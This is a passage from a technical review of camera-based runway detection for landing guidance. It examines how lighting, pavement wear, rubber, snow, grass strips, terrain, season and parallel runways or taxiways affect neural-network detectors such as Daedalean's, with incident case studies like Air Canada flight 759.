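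Darkness can even prevent an error. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) maps the starting positions from which a network fails to steer a simulated aircraft along a runway. In the morning, the network misidentified a runway marking as the centreline from some positions. At nine in the evening, it could not detect the marking and so did not make this error, but it failed from more positions near the left edge of the runway.

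Public image collections are of little use for night approaches. Bougacha and colleagues limited LARD 2.0 to optimal conditions, partly because some of their image sources cannot show night. But two of the five sources are flight simulators with adjustable lighting, and the file that describes each scene includes the date and time. A developer could render the same approach in them at noon and at midnight, with every other setting unchanged.

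## Runway surfaces: asphalt, concrete, wear, grass and gravel

In daylight, a camera can pick out a white marking only if the paint is clearly brighter than the pavement around it. This difference in brightness depends on whether the pavement is asphalt or concrete, and on the age of the pavement and the paint.

### How asphalt and concrete age

Asphalt is a mix of crushed stone and bitumen, a black, sticky residue of crude oil. On a new runway the bitumen coats every stone, so the surface looks almost black. Sun and traffic wear the coating away, and the runway turns grey as the stones show through. Concrete starts out pale because of its cement and darkens as it collects dirt and rubber.

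Fresh white paint reflects roughly 80 per cent of light. The table compares this with typical values for pavement. The last column is for a marking that has lost half its paint in small flakes, so that a distant camera would blend the remaining paint with the exposed pavement.

| Pavement | Light reflected | Fresh paint is brighter by | Half-worn paint is brighter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New asphalt | 5% | 16 times | 8.5 times |
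| Weathered asphalt | 15% | 5.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Old concrete | 25% | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| New concrete | 40% | 2 times | 1.5 times |

Weathering of the asphalt cuts its contrast with the markings by about two thirds, even if the paint stays perfect. American airports paint black borders around markings on concrete and older asphalt, which restores some of this contrast.

A network trained mostly on fresh asphalt would have learned from markings with much more contrast than those on concrete. Balduzzi and colleagues make no assumption about the colour of the markings, as long as they contrast with the surface. Their list of properties that the training data should cover includes the runway's width, length and type and the surrounding terrain, but not the material or age of the pavement. A dataset could therefore pass a check against that list even if nearly all its runways were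 dark. They also require the extractor to work on images within a certain range of contrast, but that range applies to the whole crop. Green grass beside pale concrete could give a normal value even if the paint had almost disappeared.

Asphalt and concrete also differ in texture. Crews lay asphalt in long lanes, which leave seams along the runway. They lay concrete in slabs a few metres across, and neighbouring slabs can differ in tone. In Daedalean's crop, one pixel covers at best about a metre of a 45-metre-wide runway, so cracks and joints disappear but a row of replaced slabs remains visible. *CrackAirport*, by Lyu, Starr and Yu, presents drone images of the pavement at small airports in Tennessee, which show damage, vegetation and traces of earlier repairs. The drone flew at 100 feet, so its images contain far more detail than a camera could record from two nautical miles away.

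Repairs can create false edges. Wheels run mostly along the middle of a runway, so an airport may rebuild only that part, for example by laying a 30-metre strip of black asphalt down the centre of a 45-metre runway and leaving the sides grey. If the extractor mistook the change of colour for the runway's edges, the system would calculate one and a half times the true distance and height. One nautical mile out on a three-degree approach, it would calculate a height of 146 metres when the true height was 97. This is worse than the error from edge lights, which makes the aircraft seem lower than it is, because the aircraft would be closer to the ground than the display indicated.

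### Rubber in the touchdown zone

When an aircraft lands, its wheels spin up to landing speed almost instantly and leave rubber on the pavement. Over months this builds up into a dark band that covers the aiming point and the touchdown-zone markings. TSPWG, a US military working group on airfield pavements, advises that rubber may need removing where it hides markings or numerals, even if the runway still provides enough grip.

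The usual reason for removing rubber is that it makes a wet runway slippery. In 1997, the FAA suggested the following removal intervals, and recommended using the next busier category where wide-body aircraft made more than a fifth of the landings.

| Suggested interval between removals | Jet landings per day at one runway end |
|---|---|
| Two months | Over 210 |
| Three months | 151–210 |
| Four months | 91–150 |
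| Six months | 31–90 |
| One year | 16–30 |
| Two years | Under 15 |

At 100 landings a day, about 12,000 aircraft would touch down between cleanings. The aiming point could be dark grey just before a cleaning and white a few days later. Airports can also clean the two ends of a runway on different schedules.

Cleaning rubber off a runway may also change the paint and pavement. Crews use high-pressure water, solvents, abrasive particles or grinding, which takes 3 to 5 millimetres off the surface. The FAA warned that solvents left on too long could damage the paint, and that results ranged from no effect to clean but badly damaged pavement.

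Tyre rubber should do less harm to Daedalean's extractor than to a system that measures distance from the aiming point. Most wheels touch down near the centreline and well beyond the threshold, so the rubber mostly misses the features the extractor measures.

### How long paint lasts

Airports traditionally judged worn paint by eye. Cyrus (2003), in *Development of Methods for Determining Airport Pavement Marking Effectiveness*, replaced this with three measurements for the FAA, and a marking that fails any one of them needs repainting:

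- For coverage, the inspector lays a transparent grid of 100 squares on the marking and counts the squares without paint. The marking fails if less than half the paint remains.
- For colour, an instrument compares the paint with a standard chart.
- For reflectivity, another instrument measures how much light the glass beads in the paint send back towards a lamp. White paint fails below 100 millicandelas per square metre per lux.

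Coverage and colour affect a camera by day. The beads matter at night, when the aircraft's own lights shine on the runway.

For *Surface Marking Durability Study* (2019), Cyrus, Healey and colleagues tested how quickly markings wear out. In April 2017 they laid samples of six materials in several colours at two New Jersey airports with similar climates. The samples at Atlantic City were on a ramp with only occasional traffic. Those at Newark were on a taxiway that aircraft use to leave the runway at speed, and crews cleared snow and removed rubber there.

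After a year, the Atlantic City markings showed little damage, and about half of them had become more reflective. At Newark, reflectivity fell sharply within a month. It dropped when rubber built up and recovered after cleaning, but never to its original level, possibly because wheels and cleaning equipment had knocked out some of the beads. By April 2018, Cyrus and colleagues considered every marking at Newark to have failed.

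Two markings painted in the same month can therefore be in very different condition a year later. But the reflectivity figures do not measure contrast in daylight, and white paint kept its colour, so some of the markings that failed at Newark might still have been clearly visible on camera at noon.

Cost also affects how worn the paint gets. In 1995 FAA researchers described repainting as expensive at most airports, especially busy ones, and reported that pilots often complained that markings were hard to see. A sales director at the marking manufacturer Ennis-Flint told the trade magazine Airport Improvement that airports that should repaint every six months often wait a year to save money. The company also sells thermoplastic sheets, which cost four to five times as much as paint and, it claims, last eight to twelve times as long. At Newark, thermoplastic kept its reflectivity better than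 most of the other materials, but it also failed within the year.

### A familiar runway a year later

Daedalean gathered its Florida training images specifically for the demonstration flights. Three two-hour flights produced about 40 approaches, 25 of them to a single runway at Sebastian. Those 25 approaches yielded thousands of images, but they show the runway's surface on three days at most.

Within a year, the airport might clean off the rubber, seal the asphalt and repaint the markings. A fog seal, a thin spray of diluted bitumen, turns grey asphalt black again within hours. Based on the figures in the first table, this would triple the contrast of any marking painted afterwards. The new markings might also be in slightly different places, so their coordinates in a database would be out of date.

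A test on held-out approaches from the same few days as the training images would show none of this. Its results indicate how the system will perform at a known runway only while the runway still looks much as it did in those images.

Developers can imitate some of the changes. Daedalean altered its training images to produce about 100 million samples. But making a whole image darker or paler also changes the grass and paint, so it resembles a change in the light more than a resurfaced runway. A simulator that can change the pavement alone would imitate resurfacing more closely.

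Apart from AssistNet's errors on faded taxiway markings, there is little direct evidence of how wear affects learned systems. None of the runway detectors described so far has a published comparison of its results on the same runway before and after resurfacing.

### Water and snow

A little water fills the pores of the pavement and darkens it, which can make white paint stand out more. Deeper water, when still, reflects around 70 per cent of the light that hits it at three degrees from the horizontal, the angle of a normal approach, compared with only about 2 per cent from directly above. On such an approach, the camera would mostly record the reflection of the sky beyond the runway. Under an evenly grey sky, submerged paint and asphalt would look almost equally bright.

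Texture normally prevents this, because a film of water thinner than the texture leaves the tips of the stones exposed. The FAA guidance recommended an average texture depth of 1.14 millimetres for new pavement, and repairs within two months where it had fallen below 0.25 millimetres. Heavy rubber deposits fill the texture, so a mirror could form more easily in the touchdown zone.

Fresh snow is about as bright as white paint, so a thin layer hides the runway markings. If the ground beside the runway is also white, the edges disappear too. Daedalean's operational design domain covers all seasons but excludes runways whose markings are under snow.

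Ploughing snow uncovers the paint but can create false edges. If a crew clears only the middle 30 metres of a 45-metre runway, the dark strip between the snowbanks could cause the same 50 per cent overestimate of distance and height as the strip of new asphalt.

*AeroRunway* (Bor, Pervan-Akman and Berkol, 2024) presents 3,880 flight-simulator images of 28 airports, nearly all in Turkey, in conditions that include fog, rain and storms. The images are from above 5,000 feet. An aircraft on a three-degree approach is at that height almost 16 nautical miles from the runway, about eight times as far away as the point where Daedalean's guidance begins. Such images could train a network to find an airport in bad weather, but they show too little of the surface to teach it how a wet runway looks on final approach.

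### Grass, gravel and ice

Daedalean designed its system for general aviation, which includes most private flying in light aircraft. Many of these aircraft can also use runways of grass, gravel, dirt or ice. In the United States, most private airfields and roughly a quarter of the 5,000 or so public airports have no paved runway.

Paint does not last on grass or gravel, so operators who mark the runway edges use objects instead. ICAO's Annex 14 recommends flat rectangles at least 1 metre by 3 metres, or cones up to 50 centimetres high. For snow-covered runways, it suggests evergreen trees about 1.5 metres tall.

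These markers are tiny in a camera image. On a strip 20 metres wide, each pixel of Daedalean's crop would cover about half a metre. A cone would fill roughly one pixel. A flat marker laid lengthwise would be two pixels wide but only a third of a pixel high, because a three-degree approach foreshortens it. A network trained on continuous runway edges would have to recognise a row of faint dots instead.

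The usable width of a grass strip is also less certain, because it depends on the mowing. For a concrete runway, pilots can look up the exact width, length and slope, as an article on grass strips in Flying magazine points out. If the database listed a grass strip as 30 metres wide and the owner had mown only 24, Daedalean's system would overestimate the distance and height by 25 per cent.

### Where the system would fail first

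On an unpaved runway, Daedalean's detector would probably fail, since its training images presumably showed paved runways. If it found nothing, the system would give no guidance, which is a minor failure for a pilot who can see the strip. But a detector does not necessarily need painted markings. On a test flight between two Florida airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway.

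If the detector did find a grass strip, the system would look for its database entry. Without one, it would not know the strip's width or slope and would not start guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that later versions might estimate both with onboard sensors instead of using the database. That would make more strips usable, but it would also remove one barrier to guiding an aircraft to a strip nobody has surveyed.

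A strip with an entry would reach the extractor, and the system could then produce wrong guidance. One of the six quantities locates the threshold, but on many grass strips no line or change of surface marks it. The corners are equally hard to place. If the extractor put the threshold 50 metres too far along the strip, the calculated distance would be 50 metres too long even if the height were correct.

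The side edges may be just as vague, because mown grass can blend into longer grass. If the extractor placed each edge a metre too far out, a 20-metre strip would seem 10 per cent wider and the aircraft correspondingly closer to it. On a 45-metre runway, the same mistake would add only about 4 per cent.

Training on grass strips would help the detector, but the extractor would still depend on where people had drawn the edges in its training images. Two people labelling the same image might place an edge a metre or more apart. If the outputs of the extractor's four networks also differed, the system could withhold guidance because of the uncertainty, but the networks might instead all give the same wrong edge.

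### Detection from above and from the approach

Gemici, in a thesis at Rowan University, trained networks to find runways in satellite images to help check the FAA's airport database. The dataset had 400 images containing 700 runways. The best network reached an average precision of 92 per cent and a recall (the share of runways found) of 89 per cent. A detection counted as correct only if its overlap with the true runway was at least three quarters of their combined area.

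These overall figures include no separate result for grass strips, and the task differs from landing. A satellite image shows the whole runway from above, while a mown strip seen from a low approach is strongly foreshortened and may look much like the field around it.

None of the forward-looking detectors described so far has a published score on grass, gravel or unmarked strips. Their developers mostly excluded such runways from the start. The first LARD collection leaves out runways without threshold stripes, and Daedalean's system requires a hard, "fairly maintained" surface with visible markings.

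Balduzzi and colleagues do not say how worn a runway can be and still count as fairly maintained. Cyrus's proposed limit of 50 per cent paint coverage would give one measurable standard, but it comes from inspections on the ground, so a developer would still have to test how a detector's accuracy changes as the paint wears down to that level. The airport would also have to report the current condition of its markings, because Daedalean's database records each runway's name, coordinates, width and slope but not the state of its surface.

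## The land around the airport and the seasons

The detector's box takes up only a ninth of the crop that Daedalean's extractor receives. The rest shows grass, fields, houses, water or hills, which can look completely different at another airport or at the same airport a few months later.

### How a network comes to use the background

During training, a network can learn to rely on any pattern in the images that helps its outputs match the labels, including patterns outside the runway. Ordinary image classifiers have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found that their reliance on the background varied greatly with the type of object and was notable for ships and birds, presumably because ships usually appear on water and birds against the sky.

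Balduzzi and colleagues say that PAPI lights, the horizon and other lines parallel to the runway could help the extractor. The parallel lines share the runway's vanishing point at every airport, but other cues work at only one. The 25 training approaches to a single runway at Sebastian all show the same trees and buildings, and a network could learn to estimate the pose partly from where these appear in the crop. It would then do well on a held-out approach to Sebastian but lack those cues at other airports.

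The network made larger errors on runways left out of its training, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that it had memorized some aspects of the training runways. They did not establish whether it had memorized the pavement or the surrounding land.

### What changes between places and months

The ground beside a runway affects how clearly the runway's edges stand out. The table compares rough typical reflectance values for the ground with those for weathered asphalt (15 per cent) and new concrete (40 per cent).

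| Ground beside the runway | Light reflected | With weathered asphalt | With new concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | 10% | Runway 1.5 times as bright | Runway 4 times as bright |
| Dry grass or stubble | 20% | Ground 1.3 times as bright | Runway 2 times as bright |
| Desert sand | 35% | Ground 2.3 times as bright | Runway 1.1 times as bright |
| Fresh snow | 80% | Ground 5.3 times as bright | Ground 2 times as bright |

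An old asphalt runway can be paler than its surroundings in May and darker than them in a dry August. Brightening or darkening a whole training image does not reproduce this reversal. A pale concrete runway surrounded by sand has almost no contrast at its edges, apart from any painted lines and a difference in colour. Farmland adds long, straight field boundaries, some of which appear only after ploughing or harvest.

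Trees can hide parts of the runway. On a three-degree approach, the line of sight to the threshold rises one metre for every 19 metres back from it, so a 15-metre tree in line with a corner would hide that corner if the tree stood up to about 290 metres before the threshold. A leafless tree in winter might hide it only partly. The training set in *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), which holds 6,730 real images, shows on average 85 per cent of the runway's corners but 94 per cent of the lines used to describe it. These figures support Daedalean's decision not to rely on corners, but they do not measure the effect of trees, since some of the missing corners lie outside the image.

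The horizon is useful because the edges of a level runway meet there. Whether the extractor can see it depends on the distance. Let h be the camera's height above the runway, d the distance to the threshold and L the runway's length. For small angles, the threshold appears h ÷ d radians below the horizon and the far end h ÷ (d + L). The crop extends above the far end by the height of the detector's box, which is the difference between those two angles. The top of the crop is therefore below the horizon by

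2h ÷ (d + L) − h ÷ d

This reaches zero when d equals L, so the horizon enters the crop only when the aircraft is less than one runway length from the threshold. That distance is about 1.2 nautical miles for the longer runway at Vero Beach and about half a nautical mile for the 975-metre runway at Sebastian.

In mountains, the skyline is higher than the true horizon. A ridge 10 kilometres away that rises 300 metres above the aircraft lifts the skyline by 1.7 degrees. If the network placed the vanishing point on the skyline, the system would measure a three-degree approach as 4.7 degrees.

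### Blurring the runway and the background

Balduzzi and colleagues used saliency analysis to test which parts of the crop the extractor relied on, blurring one part at a time and recording how the output changed. They did this for one landing approach each at Brno, at Buochs in the Swiss Alps and at Valkaria in Florida.

They first blurred an 8 × 8 pixel square at every position in the crop, one position at a time, which takes 12,544 altered copies of a single image. For each copy, they converted the network's output to a pose and compared it with the pose from the unaltered image. They then drew heatmaps of the differences in glide path, sideways deviation, distance and altitude. The estimates changed most when the square covered the horizon or the runway, especially the runway's corners and lines. Blurring other areas had little effect.

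As the aircraft approached the runway at Buochs, the corners became less important, particularly for glide path, distance and altitude, and the surroundings became more important. Balduzzi and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible reason is that the skyline enters the crop only near the runway.

In the second test, the researchers blurred the whole image, only the runway or only the background, and tracked how the errors compared with those on the original images through each approach. They blurred regions rather than blacking them out because a black patch would look less like any real image and could cause errors for that reason alone.

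In nearly all cases, blurring the runway caused a much larger error than blurring the background. The researchers marked four periods for further study, given here in seconds before the aircraft reached the threshold:

| Approach | Glide path | Sideways deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Brno | 34 to 26 | – |
| Buochs | 90 to 75 | 53 to 43 |
| Valkaria | 58 to 38 | – |

The period at Valkaria covers about a third of the recorded approach.

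These results are good evidence that the extractor was mostly measuring the runway on these three approaches. Daedalean had gathered training images at all three runways, so the results are much weaker evidence about new landscapes, where relying on familiar surroundings would do the most harm.

Blurring also removes detail without adding anything misleading. A blurred meadow is still green and about as bright as before, whereas a desert airport would put sand in place of the grass the network was trained on. A more direct test would place the same runway in sand, snow and a city, and compare the resulting poses. Each small square covers only 1/256 of the crop, so a square that hides part of the horizon leaves most of it visible, and the heatmaps may understate the horizon's importance.

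Balduzzi and colleagues caution that such methods cannot establish with certainty how a network will perform beyond its datasets. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* gives another reason for care, because it found similar heatmap scores for classifiers that differed greatly in how they responded to noise in the object and in the background. That finding applies less directly here because its heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses signals inside the network, while Daedalean altered the input and measured the result.

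The published analysis covers only the extractor. The detector searches the full camera image, which contains far more background.

### Terrain and season in the training data

Balduzzi and colleagues counted their images by background, found that they lacked desert scenes, and concluded that they had to collect some. One image could count under several headings, since plains and water often appear together in Florida. They also charted the images by season and weather, but the only gap they identified from that chart was a shortage of poor-weather images.

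Counting terrain and season separately can hide missing combinations. A dataset might include both mountains and winter but no mountains in winter. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a measure that would reveal such gaps. It divides the range of each property into intervals and counts the combinations that contain at least one image. They applied it only to the aircraft's position, where ten intervals per property gave 1,000 combinations and the data covered about 70 per cent of them.

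Adding four seasons and, say, six kinds of terrain would raise the number of combinations to 24,000. If 18 consecutive images count as one independent image, Daedalean's real images amount to about 11,000 independent ones. Even if each showed a different combination, they would cover fewer than half.

Newer collections cover more places. The training images in *Keyline Detection with YOLO* come from 230 approaches at 95 airports, by day and night and in varied weather. That averages only 2.4 approaches per airport, so few of the airports can appear in every season. If the snowy images come from one group of airports and the green ones from another, a test cannot easily separate the effect of the season from the effect of the place.

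Outsiders often cannot check what the training data cover. Ducoffe and colleagues noted that companies such as Airbus and Daedalean had disclosed neither their networks nor their training data. In the public LARD 2.0 experiments, Bougacha and colleagues tested the effect of adding training images from just outside the operational design domain and of leaving out individual image sources, but they did not divide the images by landscape or season.

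Simulated images can supply missing terrain more easily than missing seasons. Bor and colleagues used a tool that covers the simulator's ground with satellite photographs, and Daedalean built some of its scenes from aerial photographs and elevation data. In such scenery, changing the date moves the sun but leaves the crops and trees as they were in the photographs. A winter scene needs winter photographs or artificial snow.

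### From Lisbon to Paris and Doha

Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, compared how a new airport and other changes affect runway detection. They trained two detectors, each on 8,000 simulated images of approaches to Lisbon, all under a clear sky at 2 p.m. The aircraft positions came from recorded airline flights. They then tested the detectors on images that differed in one respect, such as the time of day, the clouds, the aircraft's attitude or the airport.

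A new airport had by far the largest effect on detection scores, which dropped sharply at Paris-Orly and fell to a fraction of the Lisbon level at Hamad International in Doha. Lindén and colleagues remark that Lisbon subjectively looks more like Orly than like Doha.

Doha's desert surroundings may have contributed to the drop, but the runway, its markings and the airport buildings changed as well. The detectors were trained on only one airport, so they had no examples showing that the background can vary. The experiment therefore shows that location matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the land. Keeping Lisbon's runway and replacing only the ground around it could have isolated that effect.

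### Recognising the land itself

Some systems use the land to work out the aircraft's position. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes one for drones. The system first selects satellite images that resemble the camera's view, then matches regions and finally small details. It needs only a downward-facing camera and public satellite imagery. But the satellite images may show the land in a different season from the flight.

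Other software classifies terrain, labelling each part of an image as, for example, forest, field or water. A field changes from brown to green to yellow over the year but keeps the same label, so the training images would have to include all these stages. No published test appears to compare how well such a classifier works across seasons or regions on images taken from an aircraft on a landing approach.

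Map matching has stronger evidence. *VISTA* (Shafferman, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) used six drone flights of 3.5 kilometres each over the same dense forest during one year. Its software divides each image into objects without naming them, follows the objects through the video and calculates their 3D positions. To match two flights, it searches for groups of objects with the same distances between them, because the distance between two clearings, for example, stays the same when leaves and shadows change with the season.

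The table shows how many of the overlapping map pieces each method matched correctly when set strictly enough to accept no wrong matches. The comparison method, SuperPoint with SuperGlue, uses neural networks to match small visual details. It came second in all four tests.

| Flights compared | VISTA | SuperPoint with SuperGlue |
|---|---|---|
| Two in summer | 68.6% | 52.8% |
| Two in winter | 67.9% | 62.6% |
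| Early and late spring | 58.8% | 22.4% |
| Late spring and summer | 60.0% | 17.8% |

VISTA's advantage is largest where the forest's appearance changed most. Its figures also include stretches over water, which the other methods' figures exclude. However, none of the pairs combined summer with winter, and results from a single forest cannot show how the method would work over farmland or a city.

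The larger obstacle for landing is the camera angle. Both cameras in the forest tests pointed straight down, while a landing camera looks ahead at a shallow angle. Shafferman and colleagues tested a slanted view in an indoor flight hall by matching it to a map made from directly above. The share of correct matches fell from 83.5 to 33.3 per cent in one layout and from 85.0 to 16.7 per cent in the other. In a large simulated outdoor scene, it fell from 73.1 to 1.1 per cent, but recovered to 55.8 per cent when one in ten accepted matches was allowed to be wrong. *SatFix* (2026) locates a drone on a satellite map from a single oblique image.

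Landing guidance would also need greater accuracy. The indoor tests counted a match as correct if the position was within 15 metres, but a sideways error of that size would put an aircraft at the edge of a 30-metre-wide runway. This kind of matching could at best help confirm that the aircraft is approaching the right airport.

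## Taxiways, roads and parallel runways mistaken for the runway

Experienced pilots sometimes line up with the wrong strip of pavement, or land at the wrong airport. Investigators have documented these mistakes far better than anyone has documented those of neural networks. Many of the causes lie in the airport's layout, which also appears in camera images.

### Air Canada flight 759

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board approached San Francisco. The controller had cleared it to land on 28R, the right-hand runway of a parallel pair. Instead, the captain lined up with taxiway C, to the right of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the approach in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018).

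The captain had been to San Francisco many times and had never seen the left-hand runway, 28L, dark. That night it closed at 23:00, and its lights went off about 12 minutes later. He expected two lit runways and intended to land on the right-hand one, 28R, so when he saw two lit strips, he chose the one on the right. The left-hand strip was actually 28R, and the right-hand one was the taxiway, where the lights of the waiting aircraft formed a straight line.

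Both pilots had received notice of the closure, but neither remembered it during the approach. The ILS could also have shown that they were off course. This was the only approach in the airline's A320 database that required the crew to enter the ILS frequency by hand, and the first officer missed that step. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours.

The taxiway's green centreline lights and flashing yellow guard lights should have warned the crew. The NTSB concluded that these cues did not overcome their expectation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest.

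| Time | Height above ground | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:54:28 | 1,100 ft (335 m) | The captain turns and lines up with the taxiway |
| 23:55:45 | 300 ft (91 m) | The crew asks the tower about lights on the runway |
| 23:55:52 | 200 ft (61 m) | The controller replies that 28R is clear |
| 23:55:59 | 150 ft (46 m) | A pilot on the taxiway asks on the radio where the aircraft is going |
| 23:56:03 | 100 ft (30 m) | The A320 passes over the first waiting aircraft |
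| 23:56:05 | 89 ft (27 m) | The crew applies power to climb away |
| 23:56:07 | 60 ft (18 m) | The A320 reaches its lowest point, over the second aircraft |
| 23:56:09 | 130 ft (40 m) | The controller orders the crew to go around |

The second aircraft was an Airbus A340, which has a tail about 17 metres high. The NTSB's chairman said the event "could very easily have had a catastrophic outcome", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* (2018).

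Nine aircraft had landed normally on 28R since the closure. The crew of the last one, a Delta Boeing 737, had also wondered whether they were lined up with the right surface. They checked their position against the navigation display but were sure only when they could read the painted "28R", at a height of about 300 feet.

### Other wrong-surface events

Pilots can make the same mistake with a parallel runway when both runways are open. On 18 December 2025, a Viva Aerobus A321neo was cleared to land on runway 13L at New York's JFK airport but lined up with 13R, where a Turkish Airlines Boeing 787 had just received permission to take off. Controllers cancelled the take-off, and the Airbus broke off its approach at 700 feet, according to Up in the Sky's *Airbus kiest verkeerde landingsbaan* (2026).

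Pilots can also pick the wrong airport. In January 2014, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 bound for Branson, Missouri, landed at night at M. Graham Clark Downtown Airport, a few miles away, on a runway about half as long as the intended one. The crew had seen that airport's beacon and runway lights and taken them for Branson's. The two runways, designated 12 and 14, also point in similar directions.

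The FAA calls these mistakes wrong-surface events. The term covers landing on, taking off from or lining up with the wrong runway or a taxiway, and approaching the wrong airport. From October 2015 to September 2018, the FAA received reports of 557 such landings or approaches and 464 such departures, according to *Wrong-Surface Events*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. More than 85 per cent involved general aviation and happened in daylight, so darkness is not necessary for such errors.

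The published counts do not agree well enough to show a trend. Beatty (2018), in *Wrong Surface*, reported 330 landing and approach events for the first of those three years alone, while AVweb's *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings* reported 596 over two years. More recent FAA figures cover runway incursions, which include wrong-runway landings and take-offs but also vehicles and people on a runway. Ryan (2026), in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, reported that the most serious incursions rose by 44 per cent that year while the total fell slightly, but these figures do not measure how many pilots lined up with the wrong surface.

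The mistake is rare among airline flights. The airline association IATA found about one report of an incorrect line-up per 156,000 flights, according to SKYbrary. The same article says the incidents investigated by the FAA often involved parallel runways, particularly ones that differ in size or surface colour. Where one runway starts farther along than the other, pilots have landed on the more prominent one. Many of the pilots had expected a different runway from the one the controller assigned.

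### Finding a runway and identifying it

Daedalean's system had trouble with a parallel runway on its first Florida test flight. Four of the approaches were to runway 12L at Vero Beach, which is 23 metres wide. Its neighbour, 12R, is 32 metres wide and more than twice as long. On two of the four approaches, the detector found several runways, and a parallel one came into view first. The system never established a track on 12L. Balduzzi and colleagues report that it gave no guidance because its estimates were too uncertain.

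Giving no guidance is the safest way to fail, but the system did so only because its estimates were uncertain. If the tracker had locked onto 12R, the extractor would have received a clear picture of a real runway, and its four networks could have produced closely matching estimates of the edges and threshold. If the software had still used the width of 12L, the calculated distance and height would have been 28 per cent too small. If it had switched to the database entry for 12R, every number would have been correct, and the system would have guided the aircraft accurately to the wrong runway.

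A low uncertainty therefore means only that the network can measure the surface it has detected. The correct runway can't be identified from the image alone because it depends on the controller's clearance. In the same image of Vero Beach, the correct runway could be 12L or 12R, depending on which one the aircraft is cleared for. More training images would improve detection, but they wouldn't show which runway the controller had assigned.

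Daedalean's system must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway. It is not intended to choose between left, centre and right parallel runways, so a pilot or another system has to make that choice.

The pilots' errors also differed between the two tasks. At San Francisco, a good detector would have boxed 28R and left the taxiway unmarked, so the display would have shown that the aircraft was not heading for a runway. At JFK, it would have correctly boxed both 13L and 13R, so the boxes alone would not have revealed the error.

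### Labelling several runways in one image

The first LARD collection avoided the problem by including only airports with a single runway. Bougacha and colleagues included airports with two or more runways in LARD 2.0, pointing out that these handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. They then had to decide which visible runways to label in each image.

Their rule depends on where the aircraft is. For each image, the software lists all the runways that could be in the camera's view and calculates the aircraft's distance from each threshold. It then checks whether the aircraft is inside each runway's approach cone, the region from which it could realistically land there. The aircraft's heading and bank must also be within limits, which are tighter near the runway. For example, the heading may differ from the runway's by up to 24 degrees when the aircraft is more than 2,500 metres away,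 but by only 18.5 degrees when it is closer.

A runway that passes every test gets the label "In ODD". If any value exceeds its limit but none exceeds twice its limit, the label is "Extended ODD". This second category exists partly because the same runway's position differs by a few metres between the five image sources, so a borderline case could fall outside the cone in one source but not in another.

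San Francisco shows how the rule works. The centrelines of 28L and 28R are 229 metres apart. Take an aircraft lined up exactly with 28R, and assume for simplicity that the two thresholds are level with each other. The sideways limit is 3 degrees, so the aircraft is also within the sideways limit for 28L at any distance greater than

229 m ÷ tan 3° ≈ 4,370 m

28L counts as Extended ODD from there down to about 2,180 metres, where the angle reaches 6 degrees. Closer in, the rule excludes it, although it is larger and clearer in the image. The two runways that cross this pair never qualify, because their direction differs from the aircraft's heading by about 90 degrees.

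A neighbouring runway outside the cone therefore becomes part of the background during training. Because of where the camera is, the network has to learn to ignore something that looks exactly like a runway. Bougacha and colleagues tested how well this works by training one detector to find only In ODD runways and another to find both In ODD and Extended ODD runways. Their test images contained 8,178 Extended ODD runways, all at airports left out of training. The first detector still found 57 per cent of them, although its training had treated such runways as background. The second found 95 per cent.

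For a landing system, neither behaviour is clearly better. Ignoring the neighbouring runway leaves fewer runways to choose from, but a pilot who has lined up badly may need to see the runway the detector ignored. The labels don't show which runway is assigned, since at long range both runways of a parallel pair count as In ODD. The file behind each scene records the intended runway, so a developer could use it to test whether a system identifies the right one, but the published scores measure only detection.

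### Rivers and highways

On the same flight as the failures at Vero Beach, Daedalean's system briefly mistook a river for a runway, with bridges in place of the runway's two ends. The river's banks presumably looked like the long edges, so the scene had the basic outline of a runway without the painted markings.

Requiring several detections in a row offers little protection against an object that resembles a runway. A river that looks like a runway in one image looks much the same a sixth of a second later, so the errors are not independent. The rule filters out brief, random errors far better than persistent ones. If a detector put false boxes in one image in a hundred at random, five in a row would occur about once in ten billion tries.

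Roads are a more common hazard, and the best-documented attempt to teach a network to tell them from runways uses satellite images. In *A Deep Learning Approach For Airport Runway Detection and Localization*, Khelifi, Gemici and colleagues set out to check the FAA's records of private airports. They collected 4,000 images containing 4,204 paved runways and added 1,000 images of highways as negative examples, which are training images with no runway in them.

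Khelifi and colleagues tested two versions of the network on 200 images containing 242 runways and 100 images of highways. The better version found 88 per cent of the runways (about 213), and 99 per cent of its detections were correct, which implies about two false detections. They don't report results for a version trained without highway images, so we don't know how much these negative examples helped.

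The result would also be less reassuring on an approach. Two false detections in 300 images would amount to one every 25 seconds for a camera taking six images a second. Roads are also easier to tell from runways in overhead images, which show junctions, bends and a road's full length. The view from a three-degree approach compresses these features into a few rows of pixels.

### Teaching the network what to ignore

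Training already includes many negative examples, because almost every picture of a large airport shows taxiways. Annotators don't draw boxes around them, so the detector learns to treat them as background. AssistNet distinguishes runways from taxiways by their painted lines, but it would have had few visible lines to use at San Francisco that night, when even the Delta crew could not read the paint until they were at 300 feet.

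Separate collections of highways or canals can extend this training, but only to objects that someone has thought to collect. Before the test flight, people probably wouldn't have thought to include a river with a bridge at each end. Negative examples also don't help with parallel runways, because both are real runways that the detector should find.

The FAA publishes Arrival Alert Notices (AANs), which are pictures of the approach to airports where pilots have a history of lining up with the wrong surface. The first batch covered 11 airports and showed the view from one mile out, according to AVweb's *New Airport Alerts Show Danger Hot Spots*. Developers could use the same airports as difficult test cases, though networks may not make the same mistakes as pilots.

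### Reading the runway number

The Delta crew identified the runway by its painted designation. The designation distinguishes left from right parallel runways, and taxiways do not have one. However, a camera can read it only from close by because it lies flat on the ground.

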